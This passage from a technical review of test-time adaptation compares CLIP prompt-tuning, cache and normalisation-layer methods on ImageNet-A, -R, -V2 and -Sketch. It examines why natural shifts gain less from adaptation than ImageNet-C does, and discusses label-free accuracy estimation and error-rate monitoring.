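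There is less direct evidence that backgrounds cause errors than that small objects do. Zooming in both enlarges the object and removes its surroundings, so the gain can't be attributed to either change alone. DeYO provides an indirect check because it was designed to discard predictions that don't depend on an object's shape. If backgrounds were the main cause, DeYO should have its largest advantage over EATA on ImageNet-A. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, its advantage is 0.7 points on ImageNet-A, 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.7 on ImageNet-C. This is mild evidence against backgrounds as the main cause, unless DeYO's shuffling test misses their influence when the object covers only a patch or two. Greying out the surroundings without enlarging the object would separate the two explanations.

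## Adapting CLIP on the four datasets

Work on adapting CLIP commonly reports the same four datasets, but CLIP is a different kind of source model from the classifiers discussed so far. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a lynx". The text encoder turns the prompt for class $k$ into a vector $t_k$, the image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$, and the class probabilities are

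$$p_k=\frac{e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a temperature of about 0.01. Small differences in similarity therefore matter a lot. If the cosines for lynx, fox and dog are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Writing prompts for only 200 classes has the same effect as a class mask.

### Prompt tuning

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, leave the network alone and adapt the prompt. Their method, TPT, treats each test image separately:

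1. Make 63 random crops of the image and add the original, which gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name, and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six, and average their probabilities.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average. The step changes only the four vectors that stand for the words "a photo of a".
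5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

Unlike MEMO, TPT discards the less certain copies and updates only the prompt. Step 3 filters the copies because a random crop can miss the object. Shu and colleagues chose to tune the prompt after comparing that with tuning the text encoder, the image encoder and the whole model on a CLIP ResNet-50. Tuning the prompt helped most and tuning the image encoder least.

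### Caches, prototypes and normalisation layers

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is a controlled comparison of more than 20 methods in one codebase. It groups them by whether they change the model's parameters, a store of information from earlier images, or only the way predictions are combined. By default, methods that use altered views of an image use 64 views and keep the most confident 10%, though some have their own settings. Methods that work on batches use 64 images per batch. All experiments use a single random seed.

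For each class, TDA keeps a cache of the vectors of up to three images that it classified confidently earlier in the stream. A stored image of class $k$ whose cosine similarity to the new image is $s$ adds $2e^{-5(1-s)}$ to the score of class $k$, which is 1.21 at $s=0.9$. In the lynx example, the score for lynx is 2 points higher than the score for fox (0.02 divided by 0.01), so two stored foxes at that similarity would change the answer to fox if the cache held no similar lynx. A second cache, of moderately uncertain images, lowers the scores of easily confused classes. TDA needs no gradients, and unlike TPT it carries information from one image to the next.

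Other methods adjust class prototypes, the vectors that represent the classes. TPS learns a small shift for each text prototype and resets it after every image, whereas DPE updates text and image prototypes over the whole stream.

BATCLIP is a Tent-style method that adapts the normalisation layers of both encoders online. The table gives the accuracy of BATCLIP, zero-shot CLIP (the unadapted model), TPT and TDA, all of which Huang and colleagues tested on a ViT-B/16. Gains are in parentheses, in percentage points computed before rounding.

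| Method | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 47.9 | 74.0 | 60.9 | 46.1 |
| TPT | 52.1 (+4.2) | 76.5 (+2.5) | 63.1 (+2.2) | 47.9 (+1.9) |
| TDA | 48.8 (+1.0) | 75.1 (+1.1) | 61.5 (+0.7) | 48.6 (+2.5) |
| BATCLIP | 48.6 (+0.7) | 76.0 (+2.0) | 60.9 (+0.1) | 44.3 (−1.8) |

TPT gains the most accuracy on ImageNet-A and the least on ImageNet-Sketch. TDA gains the most on ImageNet-Sketch. BATCLIP gains the most on ImageNet-R but loses accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

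### Which dataset gains most

The next table compares TPT's gains in four experiments with Tent's on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Source model | Experiment | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Shu and colleagues | +6.9 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| TPT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Huang and colleagues | +4.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
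| TPT | CLIP ResNet-50 | Shu and colleagues | +4.8 | +3.0 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| TPT | CLIP ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues | +2.1 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Tent | ResNet-50 | *Tempora*; Zhang, Levine and Finn | +0.2 | +5.9 | −0.3 | – |

TPT's gain is smallest on ImageNet-Sketch in all four experiments and largest on ImageNet-A in three. Tent improves accuracy on ImageNet-R but barely improves it on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-V2. The datasets therefore rank differently by gain for the two methods, though the ImageNet-A comparison is uneven because the ResNet-50 starts at 0% there and CLIP's ViT-B/16 starts at 47.9%.

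The two groups' results for TPT on ImageNet-A with the ViT-B/16 differ by 2.7 points, mostly because they augmented the test images differently. Huang and colleagues used AugMix by default, and TPT's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 53.8% when they switched to plain crops and flips. They also used a different optimiser.

TPT's gain on ImageNet-V2, though surprising after the results for ordinary classifiers, probably has little to do with shift. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, TPT gains 2.1 points on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, 2.2 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's classifier consists of generic prompts that were not fitted to ImageNet's labels, so it can be improved even on unshifted photographs. ImageNet-A is the only one of the four datasets on which TPT gains clearly more than it does on ordinary photographs.

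Better prompts alone can improve accuracy as much as TPT on some datasets. Shu and colleagues tested an ensemble of 80 hand-written prompts, which uses no test images. With ViT-B/16, it gains 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly more than TPT. TPT gains much more on ImageNet-A (6.9 points against 2.0) and ImageNet-V2 (2.6 against 1.0). Comparisons on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch should therefore use the same prompts for the unadapted and adapted models.

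The largest gains on ImageNet-Sketch are 6.0 points for OnZeta, which estimates class proportions and adjusts class vectors over the stream, and 5.7 for ECALP, which passes labels between similar stored images. On ImageNet-A, the two methods gain 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. Information from earlier images probably helps more when the shift is systematic, as on ImageNet-Sketch. But both used several prompt templates and the baseline used one, so part of their gains on ImageNet-Sketch may come from the prompt wording.

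### Crops or gradient steps

In TPT, the crops affect the answer only through the changed prompt. ZERO keeps the crops but removes the gradient step, which shows whether the step is needed. According to *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), it counts each retained view's top class as a vote and updates nothing. MTA, from *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024), also uses no gradients. It finds the point where the views' image vectors are most densely clustered and classifies that point, so a crop of the background has little influence.

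These are the gains on the ViT-B/16 in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, in points:

| Method | Gradient step | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPT | yes | +4.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| ZERO | no | +8.2 | +2.7 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| MTA | no | +6.8 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| TPS | yes | +10.6 | +5.3 | +3.2 | +4.2 |

ZERO is within 0.3 points of TPT on three datasets and gains almost twice as much on ImageNet-A. TPT takes 0.35 seconds per image, while most methods without gradients take 0.10 to 0.15. TPS does better than all of them, but it starts from text vectors built from GPT-4 descriptions of each class, so its lead over zero-shot CLIP comes from both adaptation and better prompts.

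TPT's accuracy gets closer to ZERO's with more gradient steps. On ImageNet-A it is 52.0% after one step, 54.9% after five and 56.1% after 15, which ZERO matches without any gradient steps. Running 20 steps takes 15 times as long as running one, and accuracy is no higher than after 15 steps. Apparently the gradient steps slowly move the prompt towards an answer that could have been reached by voting across the views.

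The choice of views also accounts for most of TPT's one-step gain. With all 64 views, TPT reaches 49.1% on ImageNet-A, 1.2 points above zero-shot CLIP, and keeping only the most confident 10% adds another 3.0 points. TPT's accuracy depends on the learning rate too, ranging from 47.4%, slightly below zero-shot CLIP, to 52.7% across the six rates that Huang and colleagues tried.

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) separated the stages more directly. They computed the image vectors of the views once for all runs and varied one stage at a time. On ImageNet-A, selecting confident views added 18.94 points, the way of combining them added 2.13, and the gradient step subtracted 0.03.

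The 18.94 points are the gain from selection, while the gain over plain CLIP is closer to 12 points. The standard pipeline reaches 59.6%, so without selection it would score about 41%, which is below CLIP's 47.9%. Averaging random crops indiscriminately evidently lowers accuracy, since many of them cut the object off or miss it. The 12-point figure is approximate because the experiment used a sample of 2,000 images.

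The −0.03 also depends on how their pipeline predicts. It uses the average of the selected views, and the gradient step adds nothing to that average. TPT predicts from the original image, so the step does have an effect there, but it is less efficient than using the average directly. MEMO's gradient step did not improve the averaged prediction either, in any of the 54 configurations they tested.

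The formula for the gradient helps to explain this. Let $\bar p$ be the average prediction over $N$ views, $L$ its entropy, and $z_{jc}$ the score that view $j$ gives class $c$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{jc}}=-\frac1N\sum_{c'}p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\log\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}$$

Suppose there are two classes and the average prediction is 0.7 lynx and 0.3 fox. The logarithm favours lynx, so the step raises the probability of lynx, which is already the top class. The product $p_{jc}p_{jc'}$ sets the size of each view's contribution. It is 0.25 for a view split evenly between the two classes and 0.0099 for a view that is 99% sure, about 25 times smaller. Selecting confident views therefore keeps the ones that contribute least to the update.

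Entropy is a poor guide to which view is right when the average over views is wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied images where the average is wrong but at least one view is right, which make up 49 to 73% of all errors. They identified these errors with half of the views and measured entropy on the other half, so that the way they picked the images couldn't produce the result. For the ViT-B/16, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one 50.3% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 78.8% over all images. On these errors, choosing views by entropy gives 20.2% accuracy, choosing at random gives 17.2%, and choosing with the labels gives 84.0%. The last figure is inflated because some views will be right by luck, but the gap is large.

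They also tried ranking views partly by how much of the image each crop covers. Compared with ranking by entropy alone, this gained 1.4 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 0.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-A. Only the first two gains are statistically significant. They tuned two settings for the new rule and none for the baseline, so some of the gain could come from tuning. Still, the pattern agrees with Taesiri and colleagues' finding that zoomed-in views help on ImageNet-A and hurt on renditions and sketches.

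### Natural shifts against corruptions

Huang and colleagues also ran Tent, SAR and DeYO on CLIP, but they report the results only as averages over the four natural-shift datasets and over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts (%) | Gain | ImageNet-C (%) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 57.2 | – | 25.5 | – |
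| TPT | prompt | 59.9 | +2.7 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| TPS | text vectors | 63.0 | +5.8 | 27.4 | +1.9 |
| TDA | cache | 58.5 | +1.3 | 27.9 | +2.4 |
| Tent | normalisation layers | 57.6 | +0.4 | 26.9 | +1.4 |
| SAR | normalisation layers | 57.5 | +0.3 | 31.6 | +6.1 |
| BATCLIP | normalisation layers | 57.5 | +0.3 | 30.9 | +5.4 |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 57.9 | +0.7 | 35.0 | +9.5 |

(Their text also quotes natural-shift averages of around 64% for the best methods. Those include the ordinary ImageNet validation set and can't be compared with the averages here.)

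The four methods that change normalisation layers gain less than a point on natural shifts, but three of them gain 5 to 10 points on corruptions. Prompt tuning gains more on natural shifts than on corruptions. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level image statistics, which noise and blur disturb far more than a change of style or subject does. ImageNet-trained networks show the same contrast, though the best methods for those networks gain far more on ImageNet-R than the 2.0 points BATCLIP gains with CLIP.

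Selecting confident crops can lower accuracy on corrupted images. On Gaussian noise, zero-shot CLIP gets 13.3%, TPT 8.9% and ZERO 3.8%. A crop of a noisy image is still noisy, and the most confident crops often seem to be wrong. TDA and BATCLIP raise accuracy on the same images to 15.7% and 19.4%.

The advantage of normalisation-layer methods on corruptions depends on the backbone. On CLIP's ResNet-50, BATCLIP lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C from 11.3% to 3.2%. It also lowers accuracy on the natural shifts, from 56.1% to 27.6% on ImageNet-R and from 33.4% to 5.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. These runs never reset the model within a stream, and losses this large look like collapse.

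*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) explains why CLIP-like models are prone to collapse. Corruption makes the image vectors of different photographs more alike, so the model tends to rank the same class first for many of them. If one class ranks first for every image in a batch, its average probability is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average entropy of the predictions. With $L=0.1$, that class averages at least 90% probability, so lowering the entropy further forces the whole batch onto it. Kang and Guo observed collapse on corrupted images in nearly all seven vision-language backbones they tested. A normalisation-layer method for CLIP therefore needs some protection against collapse, even on the corruptions that suit it best.

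Prompt tuning also collapses if it runs without resets. Huang and colleagues removed TPT's reset on ImageNet-A, and accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first 500 images to 3.3% on the last 500. When they used the labels to keep only correctly classified views, accuracy stayed between 59% and 67% throughout. The updates were still unsupervised, so the collapse came from learning on misclassified views.

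Real streams may also contain images that belong to none of the listed classes. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, mixed such images into the stream and had each method filter out those it judged not to belong. They scored the methods by the harmonic mean of accuracy on the genuine images and the detection rate for the others. With CIFAR-10 as the genuine dataset, frozen CLIP scored 86.5%, TPT 85.7% and Tent 77.8%. When Tent updated only on images known to be genuine, it reached 89.3%. The images that the filter missed lowered Tent's score, and they often produced gradients about ten times larger than those of genuine images.

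## Measurements that separate these datasets from ImageNet-C

For classifiers trained on ImageNet, adaptation improves accuracy far more on ImageNet-C than on the four real-image sets. This could be partly because that dataset is harder. A ResNet-50 classifies only 18.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly at severity 5, which leaves adaptation more errors to correct. *Tempora* reports the 15 corruptions separately, so this explanation can be checked on two that leave the ResNet-50 about as accurate as it is on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2.

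| Test set | Source model (%) | BN adaptation (%) | ETA (%) | ETA's gain (points) | Share of error removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 32.6 | 40.0 | 55.2 | +22.6 | 34 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 39.6 | 44.5 | +8.3 | 13 |
| Brightness | 59.1 | 65.3 | 67.9 | +8.7 | 21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Source accuracy can't explain these gaps. It differs by 3.5 points between the JPEG images and ImageNet-R, but ETA gains nearly three times as much on the JPEG images. Most of that difference comes from ETA's updates, which add 15.2 points on the JPEG images and 4.9 on ImageNet-R, on top of the 7.4 and 3.4 points gained from new batch statistics.

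Class count and stream length still confound the comparison. ImageNet-R's 36.2% is over 200 classes, while the 32.6% on JPEG images is over 1,000. A fairer comparison would restrict a corruption to ImageNet-R's classes and apply the same mask. JPEG compression would then be too easy to match ImageNet-R, so the comparison would need a harsher corruption, such as frost or zoom blur (23.1% and 22.5% with all 1,000 classes). ETA gains 23 and 30 points on those two, so correcting for class count would probably widen the gap. The comparison between brightness and ImageNet-V2 doesn't have this problem because both have 1,000 classes.

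Stream length is easier to check, because *Tempora* also reports ETA's accuracy on the batches it adapts to within one second, which are the first 18 batches (1,152 images) of every test set. ETA's accuracy on these batches exceeds the source model's full-stream accuracy by 11.2 points on JPEG compression, 3.8 on ImageNet-R, 5.7 on brightness and 0.2 on ImageNet-V2. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Even with all four streams at the same length, JPEG compression is 7.4 points ahead of ImageNet-R, and brightness is 5.5 points ahead of ImageNet-V2.

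On the ViT-B/16, the matched comparison gives a different result for ImageNet-R. ETA gains 6.1 points on both ImageNet-R (59.5% to 65.6%) and Gaussian noise (56.8% to 62.9%). Across the five corruptions on which this transformer is between 56% and 63% accurate, ETA gains 6.1 to 9.1 points, so its gain on ImageNet-R is at the bottom of that range. ImageNet-V2 still differs, since ETA loses 0.9 points there but gains 2.6 on brightness. The comparison therefore rules out difficulty as the explanation for ImageNet-V2 on both networks, but for ImageNet-R only on the ResNet-50.

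Three other explanations remain. The shift may vary from image to image, so that no single correction fits a batch. The means and variances of the features may have hardly changed, which would leave little to correct. The network may also lack features needed to classify the images. More than one of these explanations can hold for the same dataset.

### A shift that varies from image to image

Schneider and colleagues tested this explanation on a version of ImageNet-C that mixes corruption types and severities in random order. BN adaptation lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 61.1% to 60.9%. With one corruption and severity at a time, the same method lowers the error by 11.5 points. The photographs, corruptions and network are the same in both cases, so the mixing alone removes nearly all of the gain.

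For example, suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1. One corruption shifts the mean to +1, another shifts it to −1, and the variance within each corruption stays at 1. In a batch with only the first corruption, the layer subtracts 1, which removes the shift. In a half-and-half batch, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the layer subtracts nothing and divides by 1.41. The average image of the first corruption moves from 1 to 0.71, but the spread between images of that corruption shrinks by the same factor, so the shift is as large as before relative to that spread.

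ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of household objects from new viewpoints and against new backgrounds, in 313 classes, of which 109 clearly match ImageNet classes. BN adaptation cut the ResNet-50's error from 78.2% to 76.0%, but only with batches of more than 64 or 128 images (the paper gives both thresholds). Schneider and colleagues conclude that the shift is not systematic.

Their group-normalised and Fixup ResNet-50s are a useful comparison because they don't depend on the other images in the batch. The table gives errors in per cent.

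| Test set | Batch norm, unadapted | Batch norm, adapted | Group norm | Fixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time (mCE) | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

Adapted batch normalisation does better in the first two rows, and the other networks do better by 4 to 5 points in the last two. ObjectNet therefore behaves like shuffled ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R behaves like ordinary ImageNet-C, though less strongly. This is suggestive at best, because the networks also learned different features in training and may differ on ObjectNet for that reason.

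A more direct test would separate the mixed shifts. Sorting shuffled ImageNet-C by corruption raises the gain from 0.2 to about 11.5 points. If a natural shift consists of several systematic ones, sorting it should help too. Using ImageNet-R's file names, one could adapt separately to tattoos, toys and paintings, with classes still shuffled and equal batch sizes, and compare the average gain with the gain on the mixed stream. A clearly higher average would mean that mixing reduces the gain from adaptation.

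ImageNet-A has no such labels, but an algorithm could cluster its images by their early-layer channel means and adapt to each cluster. Shuffled ImageNet-C would be a good first test of the clustering, since the gain from perfect sorting is known there.

The shuffling experiment tests only BN adaptation. Tent and ETA also update scales and shifts, which might reach values that help with several corruptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show that their gains would vanish too.

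### Means and variances that have not moved

The usual way to check for a shift in the BN statistics is to plot error against batch size. BN adaptation beats the source model at some batch sizes on ImageNet-R but at none on ImageNet-V2.

This check can fail when the data mixes different shifts. On shuffled ImageNet-C, BN adaptation also performs about as well as the source model, even though every image is corrupted. A flat curve therefore means that the images share no shift that BN adaptation can use, though they may still be shifted.

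Measuring the statistics directly avoids this ambiguity. For a channel with stored mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and test values $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, the squared Wasserstein distance, in units of the stored standard deviation, is

$$\widetilde W^2=\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}+\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2$$

The formula treats each channel as a normal distribution and ignores correlations between channels. If a channel goes from mean 2 and variance 4 to mean 3 and variance 9, then $\widetilde W^2=0.25+0.25=0.5$ and the distance is 0.71. In the half-and-half batch above, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 1.41, so the distance is 0.41. The distance can therefore detect a mixed shift that the batch-size curve does not show.

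Schneider and colleagues computed this distance for a ResNet-50 under 95 conditions, covering all 19 corruptions at five severities. They estimated the new statistics in stages, starting from the input, so that each stage received inputs corrected by the earlier stages. Otherwise an error in the first layers would have appeared as a shift in every later layer. The distance, averaged over the layers, correlates with the network's error both before and after adaptation, so a large distance tends to accompany errors that new statistics don't fix.

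The shift was largest in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution of the feature maps. Schneider and colleagues interpret the early shift as superficial changes, such as brightness and contrast, and the late shift as higher-level changes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace the whole medium, so one would expect more of their shift in the late layers, but Schneider and colleagues report these distances for ImageNet-C. The same calculation on the four datasets would take little compute and is probably the most useful missing measurement for this explanation.

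The measurement needs a clean reference set of the same size as the shifted one, because sampling noise alone produces a nonzero distance. In the simplified normal channel, $n$ unshifted images give an expected $\widetilde W^2$ of about $1.5/n$, so the distance is about 0.15 with 64 images and 0.01 with 10,000. Comparing raw distances for ImageNet-A (7,500 images) and one ImageNet-C test set (50,000) would therefore be slightly biased.

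NEO gives a rougher measurement, but it covers two of the natural sets. It only re-centres the final features, so its gain indicates how much error comes from a displacement that all the images share.

| Test set | NEO's gain, ResNet-50 (points) | NEO's gain, ViT-B/16 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, average | +4.0 | +3.7 |
| ImageNet-C, JPEG compression | +5.6 | +1.2 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | +2.7 | +25.9 |
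| ImageNet-R | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures come from *Tempora*. On ImageNet-V2, NEO changes the number of images the ResNet-50 classifies correctly by two out of 10,000, which fits the flat batch-size curve. ImageNet-R does have a shared displacement. On the ResNet-50, NEO's gain on ImageNet-R is 70% of its gain on ImageNet-C, while BN adaptation's is only a quarter. ImageNet-R therefore differs from ImageNet-C less in the final features than in the earlier layers. On the transformer, NEO's average gain on ImageNet-C depends heavily on the contrast corruption and is about 2 points without it.

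### Features that the network lacks

If new statistics restore a network's accuracy on blurred images, its features must have survived the blur. New statistics don't restore accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and Schneider and colleagues attribute these failures to the learned features.

The reverse inference is weaker because BN adaptation would also fail if the shift were mixed. Elsewhere in the same paper, Schneider and colleagues use the small ObjectNet gain as evidence of a mixed shift, but the gain can't establish both explanations.

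A result on ImageNet-C contradicts the argument from ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. In *Tempora*, BN adaptation lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur from 17.9% to 15.1%, which by that argument would mean the network lacks the features for defocused images. But ETA raises accuracy on the same images to 33.2% while changing only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. The network therefore already had the features, but new means and variances were not enough to make use of them.

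Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, argue more broadly against aligning batch-normalisation statistics. They find that it helps significantly only with a narrow set of shifts and lowers accuracy in several settings, which is consistent with the results on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. They also doubt unsupervised domain adaptation in general, meaning any use of unlabelled target data to adapt a model, but that doubt is too broad given the gains of methods such as CMF on ImageNet-R.

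A proper test would use the correct labels of half the images to tune the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, the same parameters that Tent and ETA update, and then measure accuracy on the other half. That accuracy would be an approximate ceiling for any method that updates only these parameters. If labelled tuning gained 10 points on ImageNet-R, ETA's 8.3-point gain would be close to the limit, and fixing the remaining errors would require new features. If it gained 25 points, the existing features would be good enough and the unsupervised loss would be the weak part.

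The test has some traps:

- A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 scales and shifts. Half of ImageNet-V2 is 5,000 images and half of ImageNet-A is 3,750, so the tuned network could memorise its half. A low score on the other half would then understate the ceiling.
- Tuning these parameters can do more than correct a shift. Schneider and colleagues cite work in which training them alone was effective even in ResNets whose other weights were random. Part of a labelled gain may therefore be new learning, and the experimenter should run the same procedure on clean validation photographs and subtract whatever it gains there.
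- The 200-class sets need the mask during tuning as well as during scoring. Otherwise some of the gain will come from the network learning which 800 classes never occur.

Without such a ceiling, the evidence about features is indirect and differs between the datasets. On ImageNet-R, the gains from robust training and BN adaptation are mostly additive, which is consistent with an ordinary network having separate deficits in its features and its statistics. On ImageNet-A, the gain from enlarging the images suggests that the network has usable features for some of the objects but fails to apply them at the scale at which the objects appear.

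### Where each dataset stands

| Dataset | The shift varies between images | Means and variances have not moved | The network lacks features | Most useful missing measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-R | plausible, since batches mix media | no: BN adaptation and NEO both gain | partly, since robust training helps a lot | gain on each type of rendition separately |
| ImageNet-Sketch | less likely, since nearly all images are sketches | unlikely, but no BN adaptation result to confirm it | plausible | BN adaptation on a ResNet-50 |
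| ImageNet-A | plausible, since the filter spreads out the errors | unclear, since the ResNet-50 has no accuracy to lose or regain | partly, since enlarging the images helps | ceiling with labels, on a network that starts well above zero |
| ImageNet-V2 | not needed to explain the results | well supported | possible for the harder images | Wasserstein distance to the training statistics |

The ImageNet-V2 row is the best supported. The batch-size curve and NEO both indicate that there is no shared shift to correct, and two different networks give the same result. The feature column is the weakest for every dataset because it has no ceilings. On ImageNet-A, even the loss that BN adaptation causes on RVT\*-small could be due to either a mixed shift or statistics that were already right.

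### A procedure for an unfamiliar natural shift

Someone with a trained classifier and a new stream of unlabelled images can put these tests to use before deciding whether to adapt.

**Batch-normalisation statistics.** This check takes several hundred shuffled images from the new stream and the same number of clean ones, and computes each set's normalised Wasserstein distance from the stored statistics, layer by layer. If the new images are no further away than the clean ones, the stored statistics are worth keeping. If they are further away, it is worth splitting the stream by whatever metadata exists, such as camera or website. Clear differences between the groups are a sign of a mixed shift, and adapting to each group separately may work better.

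On ImageNet-C this distance predicts accuracy fairly well. Within one corruption, a straight line fitted to accuracy against distance estimates accuracy to within 1 or 2 points. The error is 5 to 15 points when the line is fitted on the hold-out corruption of the same category (speckle noise for the noises, for instance). How reliable the distance is for natural shifts is unknown. A small distance does not guarantee good accuracy, as ImageNet-V2 suggests, and a large one may only reflect an unusual mix of classes.

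A clean-data control applies the chosen method, with the same batch size and stream length, to labeled ordinary photographs. This is the most trustworthy of the signals because it measures real accuracy, but it does not measure the gain on the new stream.

Settings can be chosen on the hold-out corruptions, as Schneider and colleagues did for their pseudo-sample size $N$, trying eleven values between 1 and 1,024. With 100 or more test images, they recommend starting with $N=0$, which needs no tuning. For methods with a learning rate, the hold-out corruptions are good for detecting settings that make the model collapse but less good for finding the best one, as happened with EATA's transferred settings on ImageNet-R. If two learning rates do equally well on the hold-out corruptions, the smaller one is safer for a natural shift, because large updates do the most damage when there is little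 to correct.

None of the steps so far measures accuracy on the new stream. Two kinds of label-free monitor are meant to do this while the model adapts.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*AETTA* estimates accuracy by running the network ten more times on each batch with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. Its estimate of the error rate is how often the predicted class differs from the prediction without dropout.

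The error rate and the disagreement rate can be equal. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, 70% of the network's random variants predict lynx and 30% predict fox, and that 70% of such images are lynxes and 30% are foxes. A variant picked at random is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two variants picked at random disagree with the same probability. The rates are equal only if the share of variants that predict each class matches the share of images that belong to it.

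Adaptation tends to break this condition. If 95% of the variants predict lynx but only 60% of the images are lynxes, the error is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.41, while the disagreement is 0.095. A model that has collapsed onto one class would show no disagreement. *AETTA* therefore scales up the disagreement by a weight that depends on the ratio of the predictions' entropy to its maximum.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, over six adaptation methods.

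| Estimator | ImageNet-R, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AETTA | 7.4 | 15.9 |
| Average confidence of the predictions | 13.5 | 23.3 |
| Agreement with an adversarially perturbed source model | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 labelled source images | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| Agreement between the model before and after an update | 61.7 | 59.4 |

AETTA is the best estimator in both columns, but its error of 7.4 points on ImageNet-R is about as large as the gains it would have to detect. Some of that error may be unavoidable, because the set-up suggests that the gaps come from single batches of 64, and the true accuracy of a batch that size differs from the average by about 5 points. Averaging over many batches would remove that part of the error but not any systematic bias.

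The bias can be large. On ImageNet-C with the ResNet-50, the gap is 6.1 points for Tent, 9.2 for EATA and 8.5 for SAR, but 28.3 for RoTTA and 36.9 for SoTTA, two methods that adapt on a small memory of stored images. Anyone relying on the estimate should first check it on hold-out corruptions with the adaptation method they plan to use.

*AETTA* is more convincing as a way to detect collapse. It restores the source weights when its accuracy estimates stay low over five-batch windows or when the estimate falls below 20%. The 20% threshold is unsuitable for some of these test sets. An ordinary ResNet-50 is about 2% accurate on ImageNet-A, so the rule would reset it continually. A threshold relative to the source model's own estimate would make more sense. At the speed reported in *Tempora*, AETTA's ten extra passes would add roughly 390 milliseconds per batch to Tent's 97 if they ran one after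 another.

### Monitoring the error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious approach in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. Their monitor computes a lower bound on the model's error over the stream so far, rather than an estimate of its accuracy, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the source model's error on clean data by more than a chosen tolerance.

The bound relies on the model's uncertainty $u$, which is 1 minus the probability of its top class. The monitor flags an image when $u$ is above a threshold $\lambda$. With $z$ for an image's loss, $\tau$ for the value that separates low losses from high ones, and a subscript 0 for labelled clean data, the running error after $t$ batches is at least

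$$\tau\left(\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}P(u_k>\lambda_k)-P(u_0>\lambda_0,\ z_0\le\tau)\right)$$

When the loss is either 0 or 1, $\tau$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the bound is the share of test images that are flagged minus the share of clean images that are flagged but correctly classified. Suppose the model misclassifies 24% of clean images, and 5% of clean images are flagged but correctly classified. If 45% of the new stream is flagged, the model's error there is at least 40%. With a tolerance of 10 points above the clean error, the monitor raises the alarm once the corrections for sampling error total less than 6 points.

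If the error never rises beyond the tolerance, the probability that the procedure ever raises an alarm stays below a level that the user sets, however long the stream runs. This guarantee assumes that the share of test images that the monitor flags even though the model classifies them correctly is no larger than the same share on clean data plus the share of errors that the monitor misses. Nobody can check this assumption without test labels, and it could fail on a shift that makes the model unsure of answers that are still correct.

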